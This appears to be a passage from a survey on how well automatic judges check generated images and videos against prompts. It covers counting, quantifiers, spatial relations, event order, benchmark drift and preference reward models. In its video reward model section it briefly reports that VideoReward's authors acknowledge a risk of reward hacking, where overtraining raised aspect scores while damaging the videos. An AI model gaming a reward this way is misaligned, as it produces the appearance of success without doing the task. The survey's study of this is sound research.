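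Several things besides the number of objects affect counting accuracy. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), most models were off by less than 10% on average when there were fewer than ten objects, but their errors grew steeply beyond 30. Checkerboard or striped backgrounds and multicoloured objects also made counting harder. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) tested images containing up to three types of object, and even the best model had only modest accuracy.

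Crowding alone seems to matter less. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 10,800 images of apples, butterflies and human figures, each containing 1 to 100 objects. The four best of seven open models chose the right number from a list 77.8% of the time when the objects were spread out at random and 77.7% when they were packed into a limited area. The objects never touched, though, and Jia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which overlapping or partly hidden objects did cause more errors. So did pictures that contradicted common knowledge, as a picture of a five-legged dog would.

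Generators also make more mistakes with larger numbers, and Vatsa and colleagues report that these counting errors grow faster than the number itself. Judges are therefore least reliable on the prompts generators are most likely to get wrong.

### Whether the errors look human

The models' errors grow with the number of objects, as people's do when they estimate, but the strongest models are far too accurate to be estimating in the same way. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.2 who estimated 150 dots would be exactly right about 1% of the time, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash was right about 80% of the time.

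Gemini 3.7 Flash also generated more hidden reasoning when there were more dots, with a median of 480 tokens per answer overall but 3,146 for 150 dots. This resembles counting more than estimating, because counting takes people longer as the number rises. When Jia and colleagues asked the model to write out its reasoning for 80 or more dots, it tallied the dots row by row in 6 of 30 replies and was right every time. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number in each and added the estimates. These totals were exact 8 times and too low by about seven on average.

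The weaker models can give different counts for a picture and its mirror image, which a person counting carefully shouldn't do. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same count for both only 36% of the time. This test needs no human labels because mirroring a picture doesn't change the correct count.

In *NumerosityVLM*, the better models were off by about a third of the true number when they were wrong. They had to choose from twelve numbers, and the options above ten were 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. Choosing 46 instead of 74 is an error of 38%, so a typical mistake may have been just one step down the list.

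Models sometimes fail to report a number that their vision encoders have captured. Fu and colleagues trained a simple classifier that could read the number of dots from vectors in early layers of a model's vision encoder. The differences between models seemed to arise mainly in the language model, which turns those vectors into an answer. Jia and colleagues cite *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) for a similar conclusion. A sharper image or a better vision encoder may therefore do little to improve a judge that miscounts.

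### "All", "some" and "most"

Controlled tests of quantifiers are much rarer. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, made a test of "all" and "some" because they found no suitable one for vision-language models. For each pair of pictures, they had an image generator make one in which all or only some of the objects shared a property, then edit it to show the other case. They checked 200 pairs by hand and kept the 140 that differed only in this way. One picture might show only blue cubes, and the other the same cubes with a few orange ones added.

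Each pair came with six questions:

| Picture | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| All blue | Are all the cubes blue? | yes |
| All blue | Are all the cubes orange? | no |
| Mostly blue, some orange | Are all the cubes blue? | no |
| Mostly blue, some orange | Are all the cubes orange? | no |
| Mostly blue, some orange | Are some of the cubes blue? | yes |
| Mostly blue, some orange | Are some of the cubes orange? | yes |

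Ten models answered the 840 questions and took a separate test of recognising what was in a photograph. Only two did well enough on both for Padmanabhan and colleagues to use them in their main experiment. All ten had at most about eight billion parameters, so larger models may well do better.

The third question is the most useful for testing a judge, because a model that notices only the main colour will wrongly answer "yes". The questions about "some" are much easier, since the right answer is always "yes". The test also avoids asking whether some of the cubes are blue when all of them are, which people answer differently.

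Quantifiers such as "most", "few" and "every" are harder to find in such tests. *VAQUUM* (2025) compares vague quantifiers with images, but vague quantifiers have no sharp boundary between true and false. Vatsa and colleagues list ranges, comparisons and words like "several" among the ways that prompts express quantity. Yet their table of 15 test sets, nine of which test counting, has columns for negation, counting and spatial relations but none for quantifiers. The prompts in GenEval and GenEval 2 express quantity only with exact numbers, from two to four in GenEval and from two to seven in GenEval 2.

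A high score on these sets is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge handles "most of the balloons are blue". A useful test would vary the proportion of blue balloons from just under half to nearly all. It would also include pictures in which blue is only the largest of three groups, since people disagree about whether "most" applies to those.

### Reversed captions

The classic test for relations is Winoground, a 2022 set of paired images and reordered captions. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) puts human performance at 85.5% and the best earlier model result at 58.75%, achieved using elaborate prompting of GPT-4V. GPT-4.1 reached 69.75%, and by October 2026 VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B had reached 75.5%.

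*Test-Time Matching* raised GPT-4.1's result to 91.38%, above the human figure, by changing how the scores are used. The method considers the two ways of assigning both captions to both images and picks the one with the higher total. Suppose the scores are:

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Image B | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The correct assignment scores higher, at 1.52 against 1.45. But the original rule requires every correct pairing to score higher than every incorrect one, and the example fails because image B scores higher with caption A than with its own caption. Guessing would find the correct assignment half the time, much more often than it would satisfy the original rule.

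The higher result shows that GPT-4.1's scores contain more information about word order than the original rule measures. However, a judge that checks one generated image against one prompt has no second image and caption for comparison, so the original rule better predicts how it will perform.

Some reversals are also easier than others. GPT-4.1 scored 91% on ColorSwap, where the captions swap the colours of two objects, even before the change of method.

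### True and false spatial relations

Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialChain*, tested nine models on 895 yes/no questions about photographs, mostly about left and right. The right answers came from an existing set of annotations that people had made of the objects and relations in each photograph. The table shows each model's accuracy by right answer:

| Model | Right answer "yes" | Right answer "no" |
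|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1-9B | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.7% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.6% | 76.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 87.3% | 71.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 86.6% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 92.8% | 71.7% |

Most of the models answered "yes" too often. Given 100 images, half of them with the right arrangement, a judge with GPT-5.4's error rates would pass about 40 of the correct images and 20 of the incorrect ones, so about a third of the images it passed would be wrong.

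Overall accuracy can hide a tendency to answer "yes" because the correct answer to 63% of the questions was "yes". Fine-tuning on similar questions raised Qwen3-VL-4B's overall accuracy from 78.4% to 82.2%, but its accuracy on questions with the answer "no" fell by 13 percentage points. The fine-tuned model would therefore be worse at catching a misplaced object.

Sousa and colleagues take the preference for "yes" as a sign that models rely on what is usual instead of what they are shown. A model trained on many descriptions of cups on tables, for example, can guess that a cup is on the table. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each model's written reasoning with the annotations. By Claude's ratings, 58% of InternVL3.5-4B's correct answers came with poorly supported reasoning. The figure was still 45% for GLM-4.1-9B, which had no preference for "yes". These ratings are rough, since even two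 people rating the same reasoning agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.44). Written reasoning also may not show how a model reached its answer.

The test can't show whether a model tends to say "yes" regardless of the question or expects objects to be in their usual arrangement. A researcher could separate these explanations by showing the model one picture of a cup on a book and another of a book on a cup, and asking of each picture whether the cup is on the book and whether the book is on the cup. A model that tends to say "yes" would do so for all four questions, while one that expects the usual arrangement would make mistakes mainly about the picture of the book on the cup. The questions in *SpatialChain* aren't matched in this way, so those with the answer "no" could also be harder for some other reason.

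Models also answer "yes" too readily when asked whether a particular object is present. In the recognition test that Padmanabhan and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly confirmed the object in all five photographs of a category for 93% of categories. When asked about a similar object that wasn't there, such as a cougar in a photograph of an aardvark, it was right about all five photographs for only 78% of categories. The older LLaVA-1.5 scored 98% and 27%, respectively.

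A preference for "yes" wouldn't explain errors about whose left is meant. Vatsa and colleagues assume the viewer's left unless a prompt says otherwise, and a judge that always assumed the viewer's left would get most tests right. The paired prompts that Gu and colleagues wrote for generators could reveal this error in a judge. The judge would see one picture of a dog beside a man facing the viewer, first with a prompt that puts the dog on the viewer's left and then with one that puts it on the man's left. Exactly one prompt is true of the picture, so a judge that gives both the same verdict must be ignoring the difference.

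### When a judge goes out of date

A judge that agrees with people about one generator's images can disagree with them about another's. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift when it happens as generators change. They compared GenEval's detector-based judge with people on images from eight generators, some of them made from rewritten prompts. Three people judged each image, for a total of 23,226 judgements. These are the percentages of images that passed with the original prompts, for seven of the generators:

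| Generator | GenEval's judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The judge's scores were within about three points of human scores for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The judge also ranked Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first. Researchers often report improvements of two or three points on GenEval, which are much smaller than the judge's error on Gemini.

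The detector recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but mistook one generated by Bagel for a bench. This is partly because it was trained on ordinary photographs, where dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them.

The pass rates do not show how often the judge was wrong about individual images. When GenEval was new, it disagreed with people on 17% of images, but it passed about as many bad images as it failed good ones, so its pass rate was close to theirs. On Gemini's images, it must disagree with people on at least 17.7%, and most of those errors must be good images that it failed, because people rejected only 6.9% of the images. The main change may therefore be that the errors no longer cancel out.

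*UniEvo-VL* (2026), a paper on training generators, still reports GenEval scores but warns that a score below 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean the images are wrong. It also uses GenEval 2. People had accepted 96.7% of the images Gemini generated from rewritten GenEval prompts, so the old test has little room left to show progress.

VQAScore uses a vision-language model instead of a detector, but it also drifts, agreeing less with people about images from newer generators. Kamath and colleagues tested it with three judge models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, and each time agreement started to fall with generators newer than the judge model. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot, but that alone wouldn't explain why the decline started later for the newer judge models.

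A judge can also score the same images differently depending on how it is questioned. Liu and colleagues built the FaithT2I test set to cover six kinds of failure: spatial layout, attributes, physics, counting, absence and implied content. When the judges used question lists, rewriting the prompts lowered the scores from Gemini and raised those from GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL. When the same models instead rated how well each image matched the text, rewriting had the opposite effect on all three. Gemini's average rating rose from 3.30 to 4.12, while GPT-4o's fell from 3.94 to 3.75 and Qwen3-VL's from 3.99 to 3.77. Three annotators who checked 300 of the test items agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.72), but their agreement doesn't show which scores are correct.

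### What better models have fixed by late 2026

The clearest improvement is in counting separate objects on a plain background. In *NumerosityVLM*, LLaVA-1.5 (2023) chose the right number 27% of the time, while Qwen3-VL-8B did so 84% of the time. Models have also become much better at telling reversed captions apart. Even the best models that Jia and colleagues tested still have difficulty counting large numbers of objects in photographs, and several recent models still accept many false spatial relations. None of these studies used GPT-6 Astra as a judge, so their results may understate what the strongest models can do.

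Automatic judges also remain weak at detecting small errors in quantities. In *IGenBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro checked generated infographics and disagreed with people on 12.1% of questions about whether the graphics represented the data correctly, mostly because it missed subtle errors. It disagreed on only 2.5% of questions about titles.

One remedy is to make the judge collect evidence before it decides. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, wrote 801 very difficult prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. To answer hard questions about the dice, their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first draws a box around each die, checks the boxes and tries again if any are wrong. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. For other prompts, the judge draws lines, for example to extend a compass needle towards the sun.

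On 117 questions that needed this kind of evidence, the judge agreed with the majority of three people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% of the time with the boxes or lines. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.6 changed about 3% of the verdicts across a larger set of questions, so the procedure seems to matter more than the choice between these two models.

Jia and colleagues tried a similar idea, letting models place numbered tags on the objects they were counting, but this rarely improved accuracy and made some models worse. Several models misplaced the tags and seldom corrected them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed a second round of tags in only 17% of cases. *GenOlympiad* requires repeated checking and uses a program for the final count, which may explain why it got much better results.

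The method takes about 60 runs of the model per image, compared with about ten for DSG. It also gives no score when the judge can't draw the evidence correctly, for instance because the objects overlap. This happened more often with weaker generators (the rank correlation between failures and strict scores was −0.92). If the unscored images tend to be worse than the rest, leaving them out makes weak generators look better than they are.

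## Descriptions of events, checked against video

A picture of a man holding a half-open door, with a dog on the threshold, fits several descriptions. The man could be opening or closing the door, and the dog could be running in or out. A viewer needs to see the frames before and after to tell which description is correct.

Take the prompt "a man opens the door, then a dog runs out; nobody else appears". A video can show a man, a door and a dog and still break it in several ways:

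| Requirement | Video that breaks it | What the checker has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts on what | The dog pushes the door open while the man watches | The moment the door starts to move |
| Direction of motion | The dog runs in | The dog at two different times |
| Order | The dog leaves through a dog flap, and then the man opens the door | Both events, and which came first |
| Absence | A woman walks past for half a second | The whole video |

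Checking a description such as "knocks twice" also requires watching the whole video, because a third knock would make it false, just as a fourth cup would make "three cups" false. The same is true of "the lamp stays on", which, like a description containing "never", is a claim about every moment.

The word "then" doesn't make clear whether two events can overlap. The dog might squeeze out while the door is still swinging open. Most people would probably accept that overlap, but a judge needs a rule for it. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard list of 13 ways in which two events can be related in time, including "before", "meets" (one ends as the other starts) and "overlaps".

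### How well people check events

*Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024), a test for models that people also took, provides the most direct evidence on "before" and "after". It contains 500 pairs of short videos with captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a man waves at a woman before he talks to her" and "a man talks to a woman before he waves at her". Ten online workers watched each video and chose between the two captions. Their most common answer was right for both videos in 93.4% of pairs. When other workers saw only 32 frames of each video, without sound, the figure was 91.4%. Individuals must have made more mistakes than these figures suggest, because taking the most common answer hides many of them.

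Reading experiments suggest that a sentence starting with "before" can take more effort to understand because it mentions the later event first. In 1998 Münte, Schiltz and Kutas reported that brain responses to sentences starting with "before" and "after" diverged within about 300 ms. Their participants saw no pictures, so the result concerns understanding a sentence rather than checking it against an image or video.

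Most research on tracking moving objects doesn't use sentences. In a 1988 experiment by Pylyshyn and Storm, people followed between one and five of ten identical shapes that moved at random. Alvarez and Franconeri later found that people could follow up to eight slow objects but only one very fast one. A description such as "the dog that ran out first comes back last" could therefore be hard to check if the dogs look alike.

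People can also miss something obvious when they are attending to something else. In a 1999 experiment by Simons and Chabris, viewers counted the passes in a basketball video, and about half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. The viewers were not checking a description and had no reason to expect anyone else to appear. An annotator who has read "nobody else appears" knows to look for other people, but may still miss a passer-by while watching the door and the dog.

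Some recent tests of video models include people for comparison. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), participants looked for disruptions such as swapped frames, with no description to check. They detected 75.0% to 91.7% of the disruptions, depending on the set of videos, while no model exceeded 70%. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), annotators summarised 100 videos from which the researchers had cut a section. The annotators scored 78% under a rule that penalised anything the remaining footage didn't show, so people, too, sometimes report actions they only inferred.

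### What sampled frames leave out

Most video models process only a sample of the frames, often one per second. At that rate, an eight-second video becomes about eight pictures. If a passer-by is visible for *d* seconds and the model samples *r* frames per second, the probability that at least one frame shows the person is *r* × *d*, up to a maximum of 1. A person visible for half a second has a 50% chance of being in a frame at one frame per second, and is certain to be in one at five. Sampling can also hide repetition. If a man knocks once a second and the model samples one frame per second, every frame may show his hand in the same position.

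Sampling more frames per second helps only up to a point. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's score on their test rose from 48.2% at one frame per second to 56.2% at five, then fell to 49.7% at ten. The other three models they tested this way also did best at five.

Similarity scores have a more basic problem with order. A simple way to adapt an image model such as CLIP to video is to average the vectors of the frames:

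v = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Averaging the vectors of a video's frames gives the same result in any order, so a clip of a dog running out gets the same vector when it is played backwards. T V, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *ViTAL-X*, compared the vectors of videos with those of reversed or rearranged versions. The cosine similarity was above 0.91 for existing models and about 0.7 for their own model, which adds information about each frame's position and trains on rearranged videos with matching captions.

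Vision-language models usually receive the frames in sequence, so they have the information about order, but they may not use it.

### Questions answered over the video

*ETVA* (2025) extends the question list from images to video. Language models turn the prompt into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, and then into yes/no questions. Another language model adds relevant background knowledge, such as how water behaves without gravity. A video model then reasons about the footage in several stages before answering the questions. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.58, compared with 0.31 for earlier methods.

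For the door prompt, such a judge might use four questions: Is there a man? Does he open the door? Is there a dog? Does it run out? All four answers are "yes" even if the dog runs out before the man opens the door. None of *ETVA*'s ten question categories covers the order of events, although a question such as "Does the dog run out after the man opens the door?" would catch the mistake. The score also counts only "yes" as correct, so a faithful video would lose a point on "Does anybody else appear?"

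### Trained video scorers

A trained scorer learns to predict people's ratings without an explicit list of requirements. *VideoScore* (2024) starts with a vision-language model that accepts up to 128 frames. It replaces the part that produces words with a layer that produces one number for each of five aspects of the video, including how well the video matches the text. Training reduces the squared difference between these numbers and human ratings.

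*VideoScore2* (2025) generates a written analysis before scoring a video's visual quality, match to the text, and physical plausibility. On tests unlike its training data, it had the highest average score of the methods compared, though it did not score highest on every test.

If the dog leaves before the man opens the door, a scorer of this kind will rate the match to the text lower only if it has learned that order matters. That depends on whether its training videos included such mistakes and whether the raters noticed them. A written analysis might at least mention the mistake.

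A newer reward model, described in *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026), plans which claims to check, then verifies them against a graph of the video's objects and their relations over time. Human evaluators scored these graphs above 83% for objects, attributes and relations, but the evaluators belonged to the research group.

### Detected events and temporal logic

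Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The door prompt could become:

Eventually(dog runs out) AND (NOT dog runs out UNTIL man opens door) AND Always(NOT another person)

The middle part requires that the man opens the door and that the dog doesn't run out before he does. It still allows the two events to overlap. A similar-sounding translation, "Eventually the man opens the door, and eventually after that the dog runs out", would also accept a video in which the dog had already run out once before the man opened the door.

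NeuS-V, which Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, introduced, checks a video against such formulas:

1. A language model turns the prompt into simple statements and a formula.
2. A vision-language model examines three frames at a time and gives each statement a probability.
3. A program works out how likely each combination of true and false statements is at each step. If "man opens door" has a probability of 0.9, "dog runs out" 0.1 and "another person" 0.05, the probability that only the man's action is happening is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.77.
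4. Software for checking formal systems calculates the probability that the whole sequence satisfies the formula.
5. The method converts this probability into a score by comparing it with the results for many other videos.

NeuS-V does this separately for objects, spatial relations, actions and the prompt as a whole, then averages the four scores. Sharan and colleagues note that it can't penalise unrequested content. This isn't a flaw in a measure of faithfulness if the prompt doesn't mention other people, and if the prompt says "nobody else appears", an "always" clause can check that.

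In their tests, the correlation with human ratings (Pearson's, which compares the scores themselves instead of their order) was between 0.48 and 0.62 for four generators. Do, Le and colleagues (2026), in *FVScore*, got only 0.26 and 0.22 on two other sets of videos. They attribute these low correlations to the strict rule for "always", which multiplies the probabilities across frames, so the score falls as the judge checks more frames. Multiplying the answers to a list of questions penalises long prompts in the same way.

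Suppose a judge examines 32 frames and is 95% sure of "nobody else" in each frame where that is true. In a second video, another person is clearly visible in two of the frames, so the probability there is only 5%. These are the scores for "always" under three rules:

| Rule | Nobody else appears | Another person in two frames |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.19 | 0.0005 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Lowest value | 0.95 | 0.05 |

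With 64 frames, the product for the faithful video would fall to 0.04. FVScore, the method that Do and colleagues propose, uses the average, which keeps scores high for faithful videos but hardly penalises a brief intruder. Using the lowest value separates the two videos best in this example, but a single false detection would fail a faithful video.

FVScore also checks each requirement separately, with whichever tool suits it, such as an object detector or a vision-language model. Finally, a language model discards violations that it thinks viewers would consider negligible. These are the rank correlations with human ratings of how well videos match their prompts, on mostly single events (EvalCrafter) and on several linked events (FVBench):

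| Judge | EvalCrafter | FVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, rating the whole prompt | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| VQQA, a 2026 question-list judge | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| NeuS-V | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| FVScore | 0.73 | 0.57 |

For simple events, the formulas add little to a good model's rating of the whole prompt. They seem to help more with prompts that include deadlines, exceptions or repeated events, although Do and colleagues designed FVBench themselves to include these. FVScore reached 0.53 on FVBench without the final filter. It fell to 0.14 when they restored the strict operators, and to 0.31 when they used four times as many frames, partly because detectors lost track of objects in blurred frames.

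The filter improves agreement with raters, but it could discard a real violation, such as a woman who walks past too quickly for most viewers to notice.

### Tests that change only the timing

TempCompass, a 2024 test, made pairs of videos by playing footage backwards or joining unrelated clips in either order. Zhang and colleagues considered its questions about order so easy for people that they used ten of them to screen their workers. Their own test, Vinoground, uses natural footage. Here are the percentages of pairs in which people and models chose the right caption for both videos:

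| | Both captions right |
|---|---|
| People | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o with written reasoning (2024) | 59.2% |
| Three open models (2026) | 56–64% |
| Similarity model (2026) | 18.8% |
| The same model after training on temporal order | 22.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) reports the results for the open models, which are based on 400 of the pairs. The results for the similarity model come from *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026). A model can do worse than guessing because it gets no credit for a pair if it prefers the same caption for both videos.

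A model can prefer one caption to another because of the wording alone. In *From Vision to Language* (2026), two models that received only the captions strongly favoured those with "before" over those with "after". A fair test therefore needs a video for each caption.

TimeBlind covers more kinds of temporal difference. Each of its 600 items has two videos with the same people, objects and background, for example one of a person shaking a cup and one of the person holding it still. Two questions go with each pair, and the right answer to each is different for the two videos. A model has to answer all four combinations correctly:

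| | All four answers right |
|---|---|
| People | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% |
| GPT-5, one frame only | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, shuffled frames | 3.0% |
| GPT-5, no video | 1.5% |
| Guessing | 6.3% |

GPT-5's score collapsed when the frames were shuffled, which shows that it used frame order when it answered correctly. Its 77.3% accuracy on single questions makes it look much more reliable than it was. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored lowest (32.4% and 37.3%) on questions about how an event unfolds, a category that combines repetition, direction, speed and force. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what a model judge could do at the end of 2026.

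People make mistakes on some tests of order. On T V and colleagues' artificially edited videos, they picked the right caption 85.7% of the time when only the order of two clips differed, and 80.3% when they had to tell whether the video was playing backwards. The small video-language models tested scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the human errors may come from the test itself, since about 6% of its automatically generated pairs failed a human check.

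### "Never" and events that models miss

Weng and Huang tested whether models could reject a false claim that something never happens. For each of 400 natural videos, a model chose between a true statement about an event and a denial that the event occurs. Guessing would get 50% right. These are the results for two of the four models:

| Condition | Qwen3-VL-32B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 66.6% | 86.5% |
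| Immediate answer, no video | 8.3% | 74.6% |
| Answer after written reasoning | 43.1% | 63.6% |

InternVL's high score is little evidence that it found the events, because it usually rejected the denial even when it had no video. Qwen usually accepted the denial when it had no video.

Reasoning made both models worse because they often missed the event and then concluded that it hadn't happened. In an analysis of Qwen's reasoning, 396 of 440 wrong answers followed this pattern. A judge with this weakness would tend to accept the description "nobody else appears" when somebody else does.

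Written reasoning did help when the frames showed every event clearly. In one task, models had to track either an object hidden under shuffled cups or the positions of several switches, then decide which of two descriptions of the events matched the video. The videos came in pairs that began and ended identically. No model got both videos right in more than 9.2% of pairs when answering immediately, but three of the four did so in 70% to 100% of pairs when they reasoned in writing first.

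The type of false statement also affects which judge looks best. InternVL was best at rejecting denials, while Qwen was better at rejecting statements with the right event but a wrong detail. Weng and Huang had each model pick the best of five answers that another model had written about each video. The first answer was right 44% of the time, InternVL's choice about 48% and Qwen's about 53%. The answering model got details wrong much more often than it wrote denials, so anyone choosing a judge by how well it rejected denials would have picked the less useful one.

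### What video reward models ask raters

Reward models for video often score a video's match to its description separately from its appearance. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) introduced VideoReward, which gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the text. The researchers collected 182,000 human annotations on these three qualities for the model. Raters could also judge two videos equal, and according to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), the training method takes these ties into account.

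*Aligning Human Sense* (2026) trains its reward models on 8,799 videos from seven generators, with ratings on five aspects of how well they match the text, such as action and colour, and four aspects of quality, such as motion effects and beauty.

Separate ratings prevent smooth motion from directly raising the score for faithfulness, provided raters judge the two separately. But VideoReward has only one score for everything the text requires. A video that shows the right man, door and dog but puts the events in the wrong order might score only slightly lower. If a developer adds the three VideoReward scores to train a generator, better motion can offset that difference.

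The VideoReward paper acknowledges a risk of reward hacking. It also reports that too much training with one of its methods severely damaged the videos, even as scores on particular aspects improved.

Some rewards check one aspect of an event more directly. AR-Drag, which the survey describes, evaluates the path something moves along. A reward like this could distinguish a dog running out from a dog running in, but checking that nobody else appears would need a separate test of the whole video.

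## What preference votes teach a reward model, and what they leave out

Preference reward models learn from votes between two images made from the same prompt. A vote records which image someone preferred but not why. If the prompt says to leave out spoons, a vote against an image because it contains a spoon is recorded the same way as a vote against its lighting. The model can learn to penalise the spoon only if enough people vote against images for that reason.

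### From votes to scores

The usual way to turn votes into scores is a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each image a number r, and the difference between the numbers for images A and B gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If 75% of people prefer A, the average penalty is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1.

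Training uses only the difference between the two images' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. It also never compares scores for different prompts, because both images come from the same prompt.

### What the raters were asked

Three reward models from 2023 are still widely used. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used trained annotators, who ranked four to nine images per prompt. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected the votes behind PickScore from people who were generating images for themselves. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced its successor.

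| Reward model | Who voted | Prompts | Comparisons | Built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | Written by users of an image generator | 137,000 | BLIP |
| PickScore | Web app users | Their own | 584,000 | CLIP |
| HPSv2 | Contract workers | Photo captions, and user prompts tidied by ChatGPT | 798,000 | CLIP |
| HPSv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, and Midjourney users | Those of HPSv2, machine-written photo captions, and Midjourney prompts | 1.17 million | Qwen2-VL |

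BLIP and CLIP are older models that relate images to text, while Qwen2-VL is a full vision-language model. HPSv3 also differs from the others by predicting a range for each score instead of a single number, so it can treat close pairs as uncertain.

None of these projects asked people to choose the more faithful image. Xu and colleagues' annotators first rated each image for its match to the prompt, its realism and beauty, and its harmlessness. They were then told that realism and harmlessness usually matter more than the match, except when an image clearly matches the prompt better and is only slightly worse in other ways. Wu and colleagues set no fixed standard, and they acknowledge that match and attractiveness can conflict. Ma and colleagues asked annotators to consider beauty, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, also without a fixed standard. A rater who chooses a beautiful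 image over one that matches the prompt better may therefore be following the instructions.

The choice of prompts also limits what a reward model can learn from the votes. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove style words because users often combine styles that contradict each other. One user asked for the goddess Isis as a "renaissance oil painting", among other styles, but the tidied prompt was only for a regal depiction of her. A reward model can't learn to check for oil paint from votes on images made from the tidied prompt. Photo captions have a different limitation. They describe what a photograph shows, so they presumably rarely specify what it must not show.

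### How a failure escapes

A vote can teach a reward model about "no spoon" only if three things happen. The prompt has to contain the requirement, exactly one of the two images has to break it, and the rater has to notice. These numbers are made up to show how quickly the votes run out:

- 5% of prompts contain a requirement of this kind.
- The two images differ on it in 20% of those pairs.
- Raters notice the difference half the time.

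Multiplying the three fractions gives 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.005, so only one vote in 200 carries any information about the requirement. Even in those votes, the rater may notice the spoon and still prefer the image that has it.

The 20% figure is plausible for hard requirements. Annotators working with Gautam and colleagues saw the unwanted concept in 87% of images from negated prompts. If two images fail independently at that rate, they both fail 76% of the time and differ only 23% of the time. Easier requirements are more informative because the two images differ more often. FLUX.2-dev gets about 43% of images right when the prompt has one negated statement about a colour, material or relation, so two independent images would differ about half the time. But images from the same prompt tend to share mistakes, so they would differ less often than this in both cases.

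Nobody seems to have measured how often voters notice such differences. The annotator in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed an estimated 29% of wrong labels even though the label was the only thing to check. Someone asked which image is better could easily miss more. The share of prompts with such requirements is also uncertain. Xu et al. and Ma et al. sort their prompts by subject, such as people, animals or food, which doesn't show how many contain a "no" or an exact number.

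A reward model that ignored the requirement would predict votes almost as accurately as one that had learned it. In the example, the images differ on the requirement in 1% of pairs. If the two images in such a pair are equally attractive, the half of raters who notice the breach choose the faithful image and the rest choose at random, so the faithful image gets 75% of the votes. A model that has learned the requirement predicts 75% of these votes correctly, and one that ignores it predicts 50%. Across all votes, the difference is only 0.25 percentage points, which a developer comparing reward models by how well they predict votes would probably overlook.

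### Would more votes help?

If 0.5% of votes were informative, ImageReward's data would contain about 700 informative votes and HPSv3's about 5,900. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model trained on five million votes in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, and 25,000 of those would be informative. That might be enough to teach a capable model something about a common requirement, though much less about any particular kind of mistake. Ban and colleagues nevertheless report that a reward model trained on preference votes largely fails to detect sparse properties, such as whether an image includes every requested object.

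More votes can make up for rarity, but they can't change what raters prefer. Suppose the image with the spoon is clearly more attractive, and 80% of the raters who miss the spoon vote for it, as do 40% of those who notice. If half of all raters notice the spoon, the image wins 60% of the votes. A reward model that learned from unlimited votes like these, and predicted them perfectly, would score the unfaithful image ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, higher than the faithful one.

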